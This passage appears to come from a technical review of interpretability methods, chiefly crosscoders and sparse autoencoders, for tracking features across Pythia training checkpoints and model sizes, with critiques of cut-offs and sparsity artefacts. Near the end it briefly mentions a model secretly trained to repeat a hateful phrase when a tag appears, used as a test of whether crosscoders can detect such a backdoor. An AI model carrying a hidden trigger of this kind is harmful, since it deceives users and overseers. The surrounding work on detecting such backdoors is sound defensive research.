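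Bayat Makou and colleagues list this study among those that risk false associations by pooling models of different sizes. In their data, circuit size and the share of connections common to all conditions were correlated at 0.96 across models but almost uncorrelated within a model. The warning applies less directly here, since a claim about size has to compare models. But the number of heads, performance on the task and redundancy also change with size, and five or six models are too few to separate them.

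They also criticise the earlier study for working at the level of heads. Keeping every outgoing connection of each selected part, instead of only the selected connections, raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and by 85 in the 1.4B model. Comparing sizes this way would make larger models' circuits look better than they are. But Tigges and colleagues say their 80% rule corrupts every connection outside the circuit, so the criticism seems to apply to their comparisons of which heads a circuit contains, not to the rule.

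Those comparisons suggested that circuits change less between checkpoints in larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches on the same fully trained model agree less in larger models. Both results can be true, because one concerns the circuit's parts and the other the connections between them. But a difference between checkpoints is weak evidence that the circuit changed unless it exceeds the difference between two searches at one checkpoint. The replaced heads in the 160M model are more reliable evidence of change, because their own scores changed.

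The test that exposed the false differences can't be used to compare models of different sizes. A circuit from the 410M model can't run inside the 1B model because their heads don't correspond. Researchers can only compare what the parts of each circuit do, as Tigges and colleagues did with the three steps of indirect object identification.

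## Crosscoders that follow features through training

Head 3 of layer 5 is the same component at every checkpoint, so Tigges and colleagues could score each attention head throughout training. Features have no fixed position in the model. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the checkpoints from steps 1,000 and 2,000 learn separate dictionaries with entries in different orders, and researchers have to work out which entries correspond. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints.

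### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder at the AI company Anthropic, in a research note they describe as preliminary. They mainly used it to follow features through the layers of one model, but the same equations work for checkpoints. The researcher runs a text through every checkpoint c and records the activations a_c(x) for each token x, usually from the same layer. The crosscoder computes one list of entry strengths, f(x), from all of them together:

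f(x) = ReLU(Σ_c E_c a_c(x) + b)

E_c is the encoder for checkpoint c, and b is a set of offsets. A separate decoder D_c, with offsets d_c, then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from the shared list:

a′_c(x) = D_c f(x) + d_c

Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on using many entries:

loss = Σ_c ‖a_c(x) − a′_c(x)‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) Σ_c ‖D_c,i‖

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and D_c,i is the direction that entry i adds to the activations of checkpoint c. Its length, ‖D_c,i‖, is the decoder norm.

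Entry i has one strength per token, shared by all checkpoints, but its direction and decoder norm can differ between checkpoints. A crosscoder therefore treats a feature as the same if it fires on the same text, even if its direction changes. This is essential in Pythia, where Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, found that most features' directions before and after step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular. Matching features by direction would have suggested that the model replaced almost all of them.

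The penalty multiplies an entry's strength by the sum of its decoder norms. Suppose a sarcasm entry has a norm of 1 at each of four late checkpoints. Giving it a norm of 1 at a fifth, earlier checkpoint raises the sum from 4 to 5, which helps only if it makes the rebuilt activations there noticeably more accurate. If the penalty used the square root of the summed squares instead, that factor would rise only from 2 to 2.24, so the entry could spread to the fifth checkpoint with little added penalty. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this version for work where it doesn't matter which features are specific to one source.

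### From decoder norms to a growth curve

To compare two checkpoints, researchers use the relative decoder norm:

‖D₂,i‖ / (‖D₁,i‖ + ‖D₂,i‖)

An entry's relative norm is its norm at the second of two checkpoints divided by the sum of its norms at both. It is 0 if the entry contributes only to the first checkpoint, 0.5 if it contributes equally to both, and 1 if it contributes only to the second. Suppose an entry for sarcasm has norms of 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.2 at steps 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000. The feature looks new when the first and last checkpoints are compared, with a relative norm of 0.92, but looks shared when the last two are compared, with a relative norm of 0.57. Plotting all four norms against training steps avoids having to choose a pair and gives a growth curve for the feature.

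However, the curve measures strength only indirectly. The entry strengths come from all the checkpoints, so the later models help determine which tokens count as sarcastic. The norm at step 512 then measures how much the early activations shift on those tokens. This can reveal a faint version of a feature that wouldn't get an entry in a dictionary trained on step 512 alone. The penalty can have the opposite effect by pushing a small norm to zero, which makes an onset look later and sharper than it was. It can also make a feature shared by two different models look exclusive to one.

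Rescaling activations can also affect when a feature seems to peak. Ge and colleagues rescaled each checkpoint's activations to the same average size, so a feature's norm measures its strength relative to everything else in the layer. In a GPT-2 model they also studied, the signals that mark each token's position were very large at the start of training, so features that existed from the start looked weak at first and seemed to peak later.

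They checked the decoder norms with linear probes on Pythia-160M. For each entry and checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the entry fired. The probe's error and the decoder norm had an average correlation of −0.87, so a larger norm usually meant the feature was easier for a probe to detect. But a feature that is absent early and present late would produce a strong correlation even if its norm rose at slightly the wrong time, so the check supports the overall shape of the curves more than their exact onsets.

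### Thirty-two snapshots of two Pythia models

Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. They trained the crosscoders on 800 million tokens of SlimPajama, a general text dataset.

| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer studied | 6 | 16 |
| Width | 768 | 4,096 |
| Largest dictionary | 98,304 entries | 32,768 entries |
| Entries per dimension | 128 | 8 |
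| When most later features begin to form | Near step 1,000 | Near step 1,000 |
| Tests of effect on tasks | Yes | No |

In both models, some features existed before training. Their norms dropped and recovered around step 128, then slowly declined. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, and peaked at different times. Some appeared abruptly and others built up slowly. Once formed, most kept a norm above 0.3 for more than 60% of the snapshots.

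The shared onset suggests that most features begin to form after a similar amount of text in two models that differ 43-fold in size. The match is rough, because the checkpoints are as widely spaced as they were for the attention heads, and Ge and colleagues give no separate figure for each model. They also trained a separate crosscoder for each model and didn't match entries between them, so a sarcasm feature, for example, could begin to form at step 1,000 in the 6.9B model and never form in the 160M model without changing the overall pattern.

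Their overview plots don't compare strengths either, because they rescale each feature's curve to a maximum of 1. The dictionaries also differ in size. The 6.9B dictionary has only eight entries per dimension, which leaves less room for rare features, so it could miss a feature that the larger model represents well.

Ge and colleagues propose that training has two phases. In the first, the statistical phase, the model's predictions quickly approach the frequencies of tokens and pairs of tokens, and its loss approaches the lowest value that knowing those frequencies allows. In the second, the feature learning phase, the model lowers the loss further by forming sparse features. This agrees with the order that Michaelov and colleagues found in Pythia's predictions. But a sparse dictionary captures only structure that can be expressed as a few active entries, so it can't show that the model represented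 nothing else before step 1,000.

As further evidence for the second phase, they measured how much of the activation space each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the feature's decoder direction at one checkpoint, and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. A feature perpendicular to all others scores 1, and two equally long features pointing in opposite directions score 1/2 each. In the 160M model, the sum of all features' scores fell and then rose around the turning point, ending at about 70% of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues suggest that the initial features were squeezed together to make room for the new ones. The sum followed the same trend in the 6.9B model but ended lower, and they attribute the lower value to the smaller dictionary.

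More complex features tended to peak later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme), and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time. Complexity therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variation and is a weak guide to when a particular feature peaks. In the 6.9B model, the order was clearer for specific types of features. Features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000–5,000, while features for repeated sequences mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

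That second range is surprisingly late, since induction heads usually form soon after step 1,000. The features may be more specialised than the heads, or the crosscoder may have divided one feature into several. In the 160M model, Ge and colleagues found three entries that all fired on long repeated passages, each during a different stretch of training, with an abrupt start and end. Each snapshot after step 2,000 had almost exactly one active entry for this concept, but larger dictionaries used more entries to cover the whole run. The growth curve of any one of these entries would show a threshold in training, although the model had the feature throughout. Ge and colleagues call such splitting rare and found it mainly among features that fire often. Adding up the norms of entries with similar directions and firing patterns would help catch it.

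They also tested whether the features affect what Pythia-160M does, using 1,000 examples each of subject–verb agreement, indirect object identification and a copying task. They estimated each entry's effect by averaging gradients between two inputs, as EAP-IG does for connections. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", entries for plural nouns appeared first. Entries that mark the phrase between the noun and the verb, or the end of that phrase, appeared later and alternated as the largest contributor.

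Removing a few tens of the top entries hurt performance on all the tasks, and on the agreement task it did far more damage than removing random entries. Keeping only the top entries generally restored performance, but not on indirect object identification. The crosscoder covers one layer, and the top entries there evidently aren't enough for that task. The evidence that the features matter is decent for grammar in a small model, but there is no equivalent test at 6.9B parameters.

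### When a feature starts to matter

A growth curve shows when a feature forms, but the model may not rely on the feature until much later. To separate these two events, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B in *Crosscoding Through Time*. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 entries on the middle layer of each model. Their Pythia triplet consisted of the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The first two lie on either side of step 1,000, and the model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion.

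For each sentence, they measured how strongly the model preferred the wrong verb form:

m = log p(wrong) − log p(right)

The indirect effect (IE) of an entry is the rise in m when its strength is set to zero, so a positive value means that the entry was helping. They estimated it with gradients rather than by removing every entry in turn. The relative indirect effect is one checkpoint's share of the total:

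RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ |IE|, summed over the checkpoints compared

Entry 1067 in the Pythia triplet fires on "-ans", as in "vans". Its rounded shares at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens are 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so the model relied on this ending most at the earliest checkpoint. Several of the entries that mattered most at later checkpoints detect whole classes of words, such as plural nouns for people. Effects of 1.06, 0.66 and 0.30 would give entry 1067 these shares, but so would effects a tenth as large, so the shares don't measure how much an entry mattered. They also ignore the sign of an effect, so an entry that helped at one checkpoint and did equal harm at another would have equal shares at both.

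A hypothetical entry shows how existence and use can come apart:

| Training tokens | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of decoder norm | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Effect of removal | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Relative indirect effect | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The feature is nearly at full strength by 1 billion tokens, but the later layers don't yet use it much to choose the verb. Its onset therefore appears earlier when measured by decoder norm than when measured by its effect on the choice of verb.

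Bayazit and colleagues tested how well each measure predicts the model's actual reliance on an entry by removing the ten most important entries one at a time. In Pythia-1B, the ratio of the damage at two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with the relative decoder norm and 0.95 with the relative indirect effect. The indirect effect estimates that damage, so its high correlation is unsurprising and the decoder norm's is more informative. Decoder norms usually predicted the damage ratio fairly well, but on one agreement task the correlation was only 0.32 for the checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens.

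Their method also sets average effects below 0.1 to zero. An entry with effects of 0.09, 0.11 and 0.09 would have reported shares of 0, 1 and 0 instead of 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31. Several entries in their tables have shares of exactly 0, 1 and 0, but it is unclear whether this cut-off produced them without the underlying effects.

Crosscoders also describe some checkpoints better than others. Bayazit and colleagues replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions and measured how much the loss rose. They also counted dead entries, which never fired on the validation text.

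| Checkpoints (training tokens) | Added loss, earliest | Added loss, latest | Dead entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B: 1B, 4B | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Pythia-1B: 4B, 286B | 0.15 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Pythia-1B: 1B, 4B, 286B | 0.03 | 0.54 | 19 |
| OLMo-1B: 2B, 4B | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0 |
| OLMo-1B: 33B, 3,048B | 0.16 | 0.35 | 425 |
| BLOOM-1B: 55B, 341B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 12 |

When the checkpoints are far apart, the crosscoder's reconstruction tends to add the most loss at the latest one. This is partly expected, because an early model already predicts poorly and its predictions have less room to get worse. But an added loss of 0.54 at 286 billion tokens means that the dictionary misses a good deal of what the trained model uses, so a feature missing from that checkpoint's entries may still be in the model. The 425 dead entries are less worrying, since they are under 3% of the dictionary.

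Some trajectories are hard to explain as growth. An entry for "man" has shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, as if the model had relied on it early, stopped and then started again. The model may have done this, or a different entry may have represented the word at 4 billion tokens, as with the entries for repeated passages in Pythia-160M. More checkpoints between 1 and 286 billion tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

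### Births and deaths in separate dictionaries

Researchers can also train an ordinary sparse autoencoder at each checkpoint and link the dictionaries. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* with a method called SAE-Track. Each autoencoder starts from the weights of the previous one, so entry 500 at one checkpoint continues as entry 500 at the next. They justify this with a bound on how far activations can move in a single training step. But most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound only weakly supports the method. An entry may also keep its meaning partly because it starts from the previous autoencoder's weights, although Xu and colleagues report that autoencoders trained in the usual way behaved similarly.

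They measured a feature's formation without using decoder norms. For each feature, they took the 25 tokens that activated it most at the final checkpoint. At every checkpoint, they then scored the feature by calculating the average similarity between the model's activations on those tokens and subtracting the average similarity for random tokens. If those averages were 0.6 and 0.2, the feature would score 0.4.

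In Pythia-410M, features for single words scored high from the start, because even an untrained model produces similar activations for copies of the same word. Features for broader concepts started low, and most rose smoothly. Xu and colleagues conclude that formation is mostly gradual, whereas Ge and colleagues found both gradual and abrupt cases. Their different measures could explain the difference. No sparsity penalty acts on the similarity between activations, so it can rise while the penalty still holds a decoder norm near zero. But choosing the tokens at the final checkpoint leaves out features that disappeared earlier. The two results also come from different layers and models.

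In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained each autoencoder independently and matched the entries afterwards. They used four layers each from Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. For every two neighbouring checkpoints, they correlated the entries' strengths over 20,000 token positions and paired the entries to maximize the total correlation. They accepted a pair only if its correlation was at least 0.5. They counted an unmatched entry at the earlier checkpoint as a death and one at the later checkpoint as a birth.

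This cut-off can create apparent births and deaths. Suppose a sarcasm entry's correlations from one checkpoint to the next are 0.62, 0.55, 0.49 and 0.58. With a cut-off of 0.5, the third transition counts as the death of one feature and the birth of another, but with a cut-off of 0.45, a single feature survives throughout. A second cut-off requires an entry to fire on at least 0.5% of the tokens, or 100 of the 20,000. An entry that fired on 90 tokens at one checkpoint and 110 at the next would count as a birth, and a feature that always fires on fewer than 100 would never be counted. Missing rare features is a serious limitation for studying model size, because both the quantization model and the superposition account predict that they appear last.

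Chance differences between autoencoders add more false births and deaths. Stecher and colleagues report that features are born and die about 40 times faster per step in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Suppose mismatches caused 300 false births at every transition. The first transition covers 1,000 steps and the second covers 9,000, so the rate of false births per step would fall ninefold even if nothing in the model had changed. But the total number of birth events also fell, so the early burst isn't just an artefact of this kind. The 160M model had about 1.29 million birth events in the first 1,000 steps and only 154,000 in the next 9,000, counting each token on which a newborn feature fires. The factor of 40 is still hard to take literally. Training two autoencoders on the same checkpoint and matching them would show how many births to expect from chance.

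About 50 features in each model persisted through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start of training. Of these, 73% in the 160M model and 59% in the 410M model were already present at step 1,000. Stecher and colleagues argue that their choice of four checkpoints doesn't explain this result, because requiring all six raises the 160M model's share to 100%. But any feature present at all six checkpoints must be present at the first, which is step 1,000, so that share is 100% by definition.

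The ablations provide an example of features that exist before they have much effect on the model's loss. In the 160M model, the persistent features' firing patterns at step 1,000 already resembled their final ones. But the loss added by removing all of them together kept rising during training, apart from a dip at step 120,000, and ended at 0.90. In the 410M model, the added loss was high throughout and ended at 0.52. Almost all of the added loss in the 160M model came from 19 hard-to-interpret features, many of which fire on broken characters and similar noise. Removing the 32 more interpretable features together added almost no loss, so it's unclear whether the same delay applies to a feature like sarcasm.

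Deaths can also reflect a change in a whole layer. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active entries in the 160M model's last layer fell from 612 to 39. Training the final autoencoder on ten times as much data yielded 38 entries instead of 37, so too little autoencoder training wasn't the cause. The 410M model's last layer still had about 580 active entries, and the 160M model's three other layers each had between 673 and 908 at the end of training. The drop looks like the late deterioration that Godey and colleagues found in small Pythia models, although Stecher and colleagues report that the 160M model's validation loss kept falling during this time. Like saturation, the drop could produce a false threshold between 160M and 410M if researchers compared only the last layers of the finished models.

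## Deciding whether a feature exists only in the larger model

The crosscoders used to follow features through Pythia's training joined checkpoints of one model, which all have the same width, layers and tokenizer. A crosscoder can also join a small model to a large one. The researcher looks for exclusive features, meaning entries whose output goes almost entirely to one model. Crosscoders can produce entries exclusive to the large model even for features that both models have, so such an entry doesn't prove that the small model lacks the feature.

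### Joining models of different sizes

Unequal widths are the easiest problem to handle. The two models share only the list of entry strengths, so the crosscoder's equations work unchanged. In a crosscoder for Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B, each entry would have a direction of 1,024 numbers in the first model and 4,096 in the second. Researchers can still compare the lengths of the two directions, but they can't measure the angle between them as they could with two checkpoints of the same model.

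Comparing lengths makes sense only if the two models' activations are on the same scale. Suppose typical activations have a length of 10 in the small model and 50 in the large one, and a sarcasm feature makes up a tenth of that length in both. The feature's lengths would be 1 and 5, so the large model would have 83% of the combined length even though the feature is equally prominent in both. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 2B had longer activations than the base version, which slightly skewed the comparison for shared entries towards the chat model.

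Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, avoided the problem by rescaling both models' activations to a median length of √((d_A + d_B)/2), where d_A and d_B are the models' widths. For Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B, that length would be about 51. They also excluded any activation more than twice as long as the median of its batch, because Qwen3-8B produced some up to ten times as long as the median, especially on the first token of a text. A crosscoder trained this way can't learn a feature that fires only on the excluded tokens.

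The researcher also has to choose a layer in each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the middle layers, but these aren't always the best match. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the layer of the larger one whose activations correlated best with it. The halfway point of Pythia-70M matched a point only a third of the way through Pythia-160M. If the layers are badly matched, a feature that the small model forms slightly deeper than the chosen layer will look exclusive to the large model.

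All Pythia models split text into the same tokens, so their activations line up automatically. Models from different families need an alignment step. For example, when one tokenizer keeps "1989" whole and another splits it into "198" and "9", Jiralerspong and Bricken's procedure extends the shorter piece until the text matches, then pairs the activations at the last token of each piece. It aligned about 99% of 1,000 sample texts for both pairs of models they studied.

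### Where to draw the line

The usual test of exclusivity is the relative decoder norm, which here is the large model's share of an entry's total norm. Minder and colleagues use a different score that also runs from 0 to 1. If L is the norm in the large model and S the norm in the small one, it is

½ × ((L − S) / max(L, S) + 1)

Suppose a sarcasm entry has a norm of 1.0 in a 6.9B model, and a researcher compares that model with three smaller ones:

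| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm in the smaller model | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Large model's share | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Smaller model's result, share cut-off at 0.9 | absent | present | present |
| Minder and colleagues' score | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Smaller model's result, score cut-off at 0.9 | absent | absent | present |

The feature grows at every step, but both cut-offs make it seem to go from absent to present at a single step, and they place that change at different model sizes. A share of 0.9 means that the large model's norm is nine times the small one's, while a score of 0.9 means it is five times as large.

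Researchers don't agree on the cut-off either. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues call an entry exclusive if one model's share is above 0.95, though they describe their Anthropic research note, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, as preliminary. Jiralerspong and Bricken use 0.8 in their simulations, a cut-off that would move the onset of sarcasm to 1B. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) treats entries between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared. By that standard, sarcasm would not be shared with any of the three smaller models.

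*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) sets the boundaries by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the scores of all entries, which avoids choosing a number by hand. But the boundaries can then differ between pairs of models, so the same norm might count as shared at 410M and exclusive at 1B.

### Exclusive features that the penalty creates

Plotting the norms instead of applying a cut-off would seem to solve the problem, but the crosscoder's sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, can distort the norms themselves. Take the simple case of one entry that always fires at strength 1. If the feature's true strength in a model is s and the crosscoder gives it a norm of n, that model adds this amount to the loss:

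(s − n)² + λn

The loss is lowest when n = s − λ/2, or when n = 0 if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the penalty takes 0.2 off every norm that is large enough and removes the rest:

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Norm after the penalty | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 6.9B model's share | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | – |

Even the continuous curve now shows a threshold between 410M and 1B parameters. The small models still contain the feature, but it is in the part of their activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. Minder and colleagues call this effect complete shrinkage.

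They also describe latent decoupling, a fault in which the crosscoder splits a shared feature into two entries, one for each model. The L1 penalty doesn't prevent this, because a shared entry with a norm of 1 in both models adds 2λ to the loss whenever it fires at strength 1, and two separate entries with a norm of 1 each add the same total.

Splitting is especially likely to matter when the models differ in size. Suppose both models recognise obvious sarcasm but only the large one recognises subtle sarcasm. The accurate description is a shared entry for obvious sarcasm and a large-only entry for subtle sarcasm, but an L1 crosscoder can do equally well with a large-only entry for all sarcasm and a small-only entry for the obvious kind. Anyone who looked only at the large-only entries would wrongly conclude that the small model couldn't recognise sarcasm at all.

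### Testing whether an exclusive feature is real

Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. Take an entry that seems exclusive to the chat model, with strength f(x) on text x and direction d in the chat model. For each model, the test finds the multiple β of this entry that best fits a target y(x):

minimise over β: Σ ‖β f(x) d − y(x)‖²

The test does this with two targets. The first is the part of the activations that the model's other entries leave unexplained. If the base model's β is a sizeable fraction of the chat model's, the base model has the feature too and the crosscoder has shrunk it away. If the same ratio is high for the second target, the crosscoder's reconstruction, other entries are representing the feature in the base model, which is a sign of decoupling. Minder and colleagues accept an entry as truly chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the first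 target and below 0.5 for the second.

An L1 crosscoder trained on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B produced 3,176 entries that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the test. The first ratio reached about 0.5 for some of these entries, and values of the second overlapped heavily with those for shared entries.

Their remedy is BatchTopK, a different way of keeping the dictionary sparse. For a batch of n texts, the crosscoder multiplies each entry's strength on each text by the entry's total norm, then keeps the n × k largest results. It doesn't penalize the norms, so nothing pushes a small one to zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting, because on obvious sarcasm the split version uses two of the limited places and the shared version uses one. With k = 100, most of the exclusive entries passed the test. The norm-based score also became informative, correlating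 with the two ratios at 0.87 and 0.73.

Minder and colleagues then checked whether the entries matter for behaviour. They added selected chat entries to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the gap between its predictions and the real chat model's. They compared the top half of the entries, which the score ranked as most chat-specific, with the bottom half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a reply and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half did better than the top half. This is good evidence that an L1 crosscoder's norms are a poor guide to which entries are specific to one model, at least for this layer of Gemma. Minder and colleagues report similar problems in an L1 crosscoder trained by other researchers and in Llama 3 models.

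The test doesn't transfer directly to models of different sizes. It places the chat model's direction d in the base model's activations, which works because the two versions have the same width and one started as a copy of the other. A direction of 4,096 numbers has no meaning in a model of width 1,024. A researcher could fit a new direction in the small model instead of fitting a single multiple of d, but would then need a control, because a direction for anything that tends to accompany sarcasm would also fit well.

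The 0.2 cut-off can also make a faint feature look absent. In the sarcasm example, the feature's true strength at 410M is 0.15 times its strength at 6.9B, so the test would confirm it as exclusive to the 6.9B model. Reporting the ratio at every model size would be more useful for telling whether a feature emerges gradually.

### Competition for a place in the dictionary

Even correctly identified exclusive entries can be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of a small model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, using the L1 penalty. The exclusive entries fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many of them fired on text with nothing obvious in common.

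They suggest that the cause is competition for space. Suppose that, for each model it serves, an entry lowers the rebuilding error by 5 and adds a penalty of 2. An exclusive entry then gives a net improvement of 3, and a shared entry gives 6. When places are limited, the crosscoder therefore favours shared features, and an exclusive entry has to combine several features to be worth including. The large model's sarcasm feature might then share an entry with several unrelated features, or have no entry at all.

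Simulated data with known features support this explanation. When the data had 450 true features and the dictionary had room for 4,096 entries, exclusive and shared entries fired about equally often. With 700 true features and 1,024 entries, the exclusive entries fired more often. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think real models resemble the second case, because even their largest dictionaries are far too small to cover everything a model represents.

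To relieve the pressure, they set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 entries as designated shared features. Each has the same direction in both models and is given only 10–20% of the usual penalty, so these entries can represent much of what the models have in common. The exclusive entries then fired about as often as the shared ones, and most had a single recognisable meaning.

They also ran what was in effect a positive control, on a model that its developers had secretly trained to repeat a hateful phrase when a certain tag appeared. About 90% of the model's exclusive entries related to the phrase or the tag. But this shows only that the method can find a difference that training has made very strong, and a faint feature in a small model is much harder to find. The designated entries also can't have the same direction in models of different widths, though they could be given the same norm,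 an option that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention.

Models of different sizes may not show the same pattern, because one doesn't start as a copy of the other. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, each trained from scratch. Entries exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model fired more often than shared entries, but those exclusive to the dense model fired less often. The dense model also had far more exclusive entries.

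Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of exclusive entries in the two models they compared, and they couldn't fully explain why. In a comparison between a small and a large model, nearly equal numbers would be a reason to doubt the large model's exclusive entries. If larger models mostly add features to those of smaller ones, few entries should be exclusive to the small model. The number found there therefore gives a rough estimate of how many of the large model's exclusive entries are false. This estimate would be too high if the large model had replaced some broad features with several narrower ones.

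### Reserving entries for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder takes this idea further by dividing the dictionary into three parts before training. In the main version, 5% of the 131,072 entries can read and write only the first model's activations, 5% only the second's, and 90% both. An exclusive entry therefore has a norm of exactly zero in the other model.

The design improves the search for exclusive features but makes the norms useless for measuring gradual growth. In all three comparisons from the sarcasm example, any entry in the 6.9B model's reserved part would have a share of 1.00, however strong the feature is in the smaller model.

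Reserved entries may also fill up even when the models don't differ. Training adjusts a reserved entry to lower the reconstruction error for its own model, and a feature that both models have can do that if the shared entries haven't already captured it. A dedicated crosscoder trained on two Pythia-410M runs that differ only in seed would probably still fill thousands of "exclusive" entries. Running that comparison would show how many to expect from the design alone.

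Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the dedicated crosscoder on simulated data with 2,048 features, 102 of them exclusive. It recovered more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder did, but it generally produced more false positives, including shared features that it placed in a part reserved for exclusive ones. They argue that this is a good trade when searching a new model for dangerous behaviour, since researchers can check and discard false positives. But false positives are the error to avoid when deciding whether a small model lacks a feature.

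The dedicated crosscoder also beat one with designated shared features, but that comparison seems unfair. The simulation gives the second model's features different directions from the first model's, while the designated entries must have the same direction in both models, so they could hardly have represented the shared features well.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two real models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Nobody knows which features are truly exclusive to either one, so they devised an exclusivity score. They trained an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed offset) to translate one model's activations into the other's. They strengthened a feature in its own model and its translation in the other model, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the resulting text from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a score of 5 means the effect didn't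 transfer.

Entries from the dedicated crosscoder's reserved parts scored 5 more often than the most one-sided entries of a standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1. The standard crosscoder used BatchTopK, and the median share among its 500 entries that leaned most towards Llama was only 0.88, so a cut-off of 0.9 would have rejected more than half of them. A cut-off that works for one crosscoder may yield almost no exclusive features in another.

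A score of 5 doesn't establish that the other model lacks the feature. In one example, strengthening a Llama feature for floating islands made Llama write about island resorts, while the translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen surely represents islands somehow, so the map more likely translated this direction badly. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that the other model has no directly corresponding direction, not that it lacks the concept. A small model could likewise represent sarcasm in a way that a simple map can't find.

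The method found some convincing differences. In Qwen, one exclusive entry controlled how closely answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had an entry that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, which Jiralerspong and Bricken hadn't expected. But they report that most exclusive entries don't match any meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend using the crosscoder as a first screen. An exclusive entry is therefore a candidate for testing in smaller models by other methods.

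### Carrying features from one size to another

Instead of looking for features that don't match, Chen and colleagues start by assuming that two sizes represent things in similar ways and measure how far that assumption holds. They train two affine maps at once, one from the small model's activations h to the large model's and one in the opposite direction:

upward: h ↦ hP + b

The training loss is the error of both translations plus a penalty if translating there and back doesn't return the original activations. Chen and colleagues tested the maps by running text through the first part of one model, translating the activations and finishing in the other model. They measured loss on web text, where lower is better:

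| | Pythia 70M and 160M | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma 2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Large model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Start in small, finish in large | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Start in large, finish in small | 4.21 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Large to small and back to large | 3.29 | 2.81 | 2.66 |

The GPT-2 models fit together very well, since starting in the small one and finishing in the medium one gives almost exactly the small model's own loss. In the Pythia and Gemma families, the combination does clearly worse than either model alone. Chen and colleagues describe the losses as close to those of the original models, which overstates the result for these two pairs.

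The last row shows that Pythia-160M's activations can pass through the 70M model's narrower space and return with little damage. The training loss rewards reversible maps, so the downward map may preserve information in directions that the 70M model itself barely uses. The result therefore doesn't show that the 70M model has all of the 160M model's features.

The same maps can transfer a whole dictionary. If a sparse autoencoder for the small model has encoder weights W_e and decoder weights W_d, its equivalent for the large model has encoder weights P_down W_e and decoder weights W_d P_up. This requires no further training, but the result is poor. For the Gemma models, Chen and colleagues report that it leaves 21–42% of the variation unexplained. Part of the reason is that a dictionary from the 70M model can use at most 512 independent directions, while the 160M model has 768 dimensions.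 Even so, training the transferred dictionary further reached a given quality with 30–50% less computation than starting from scratch.

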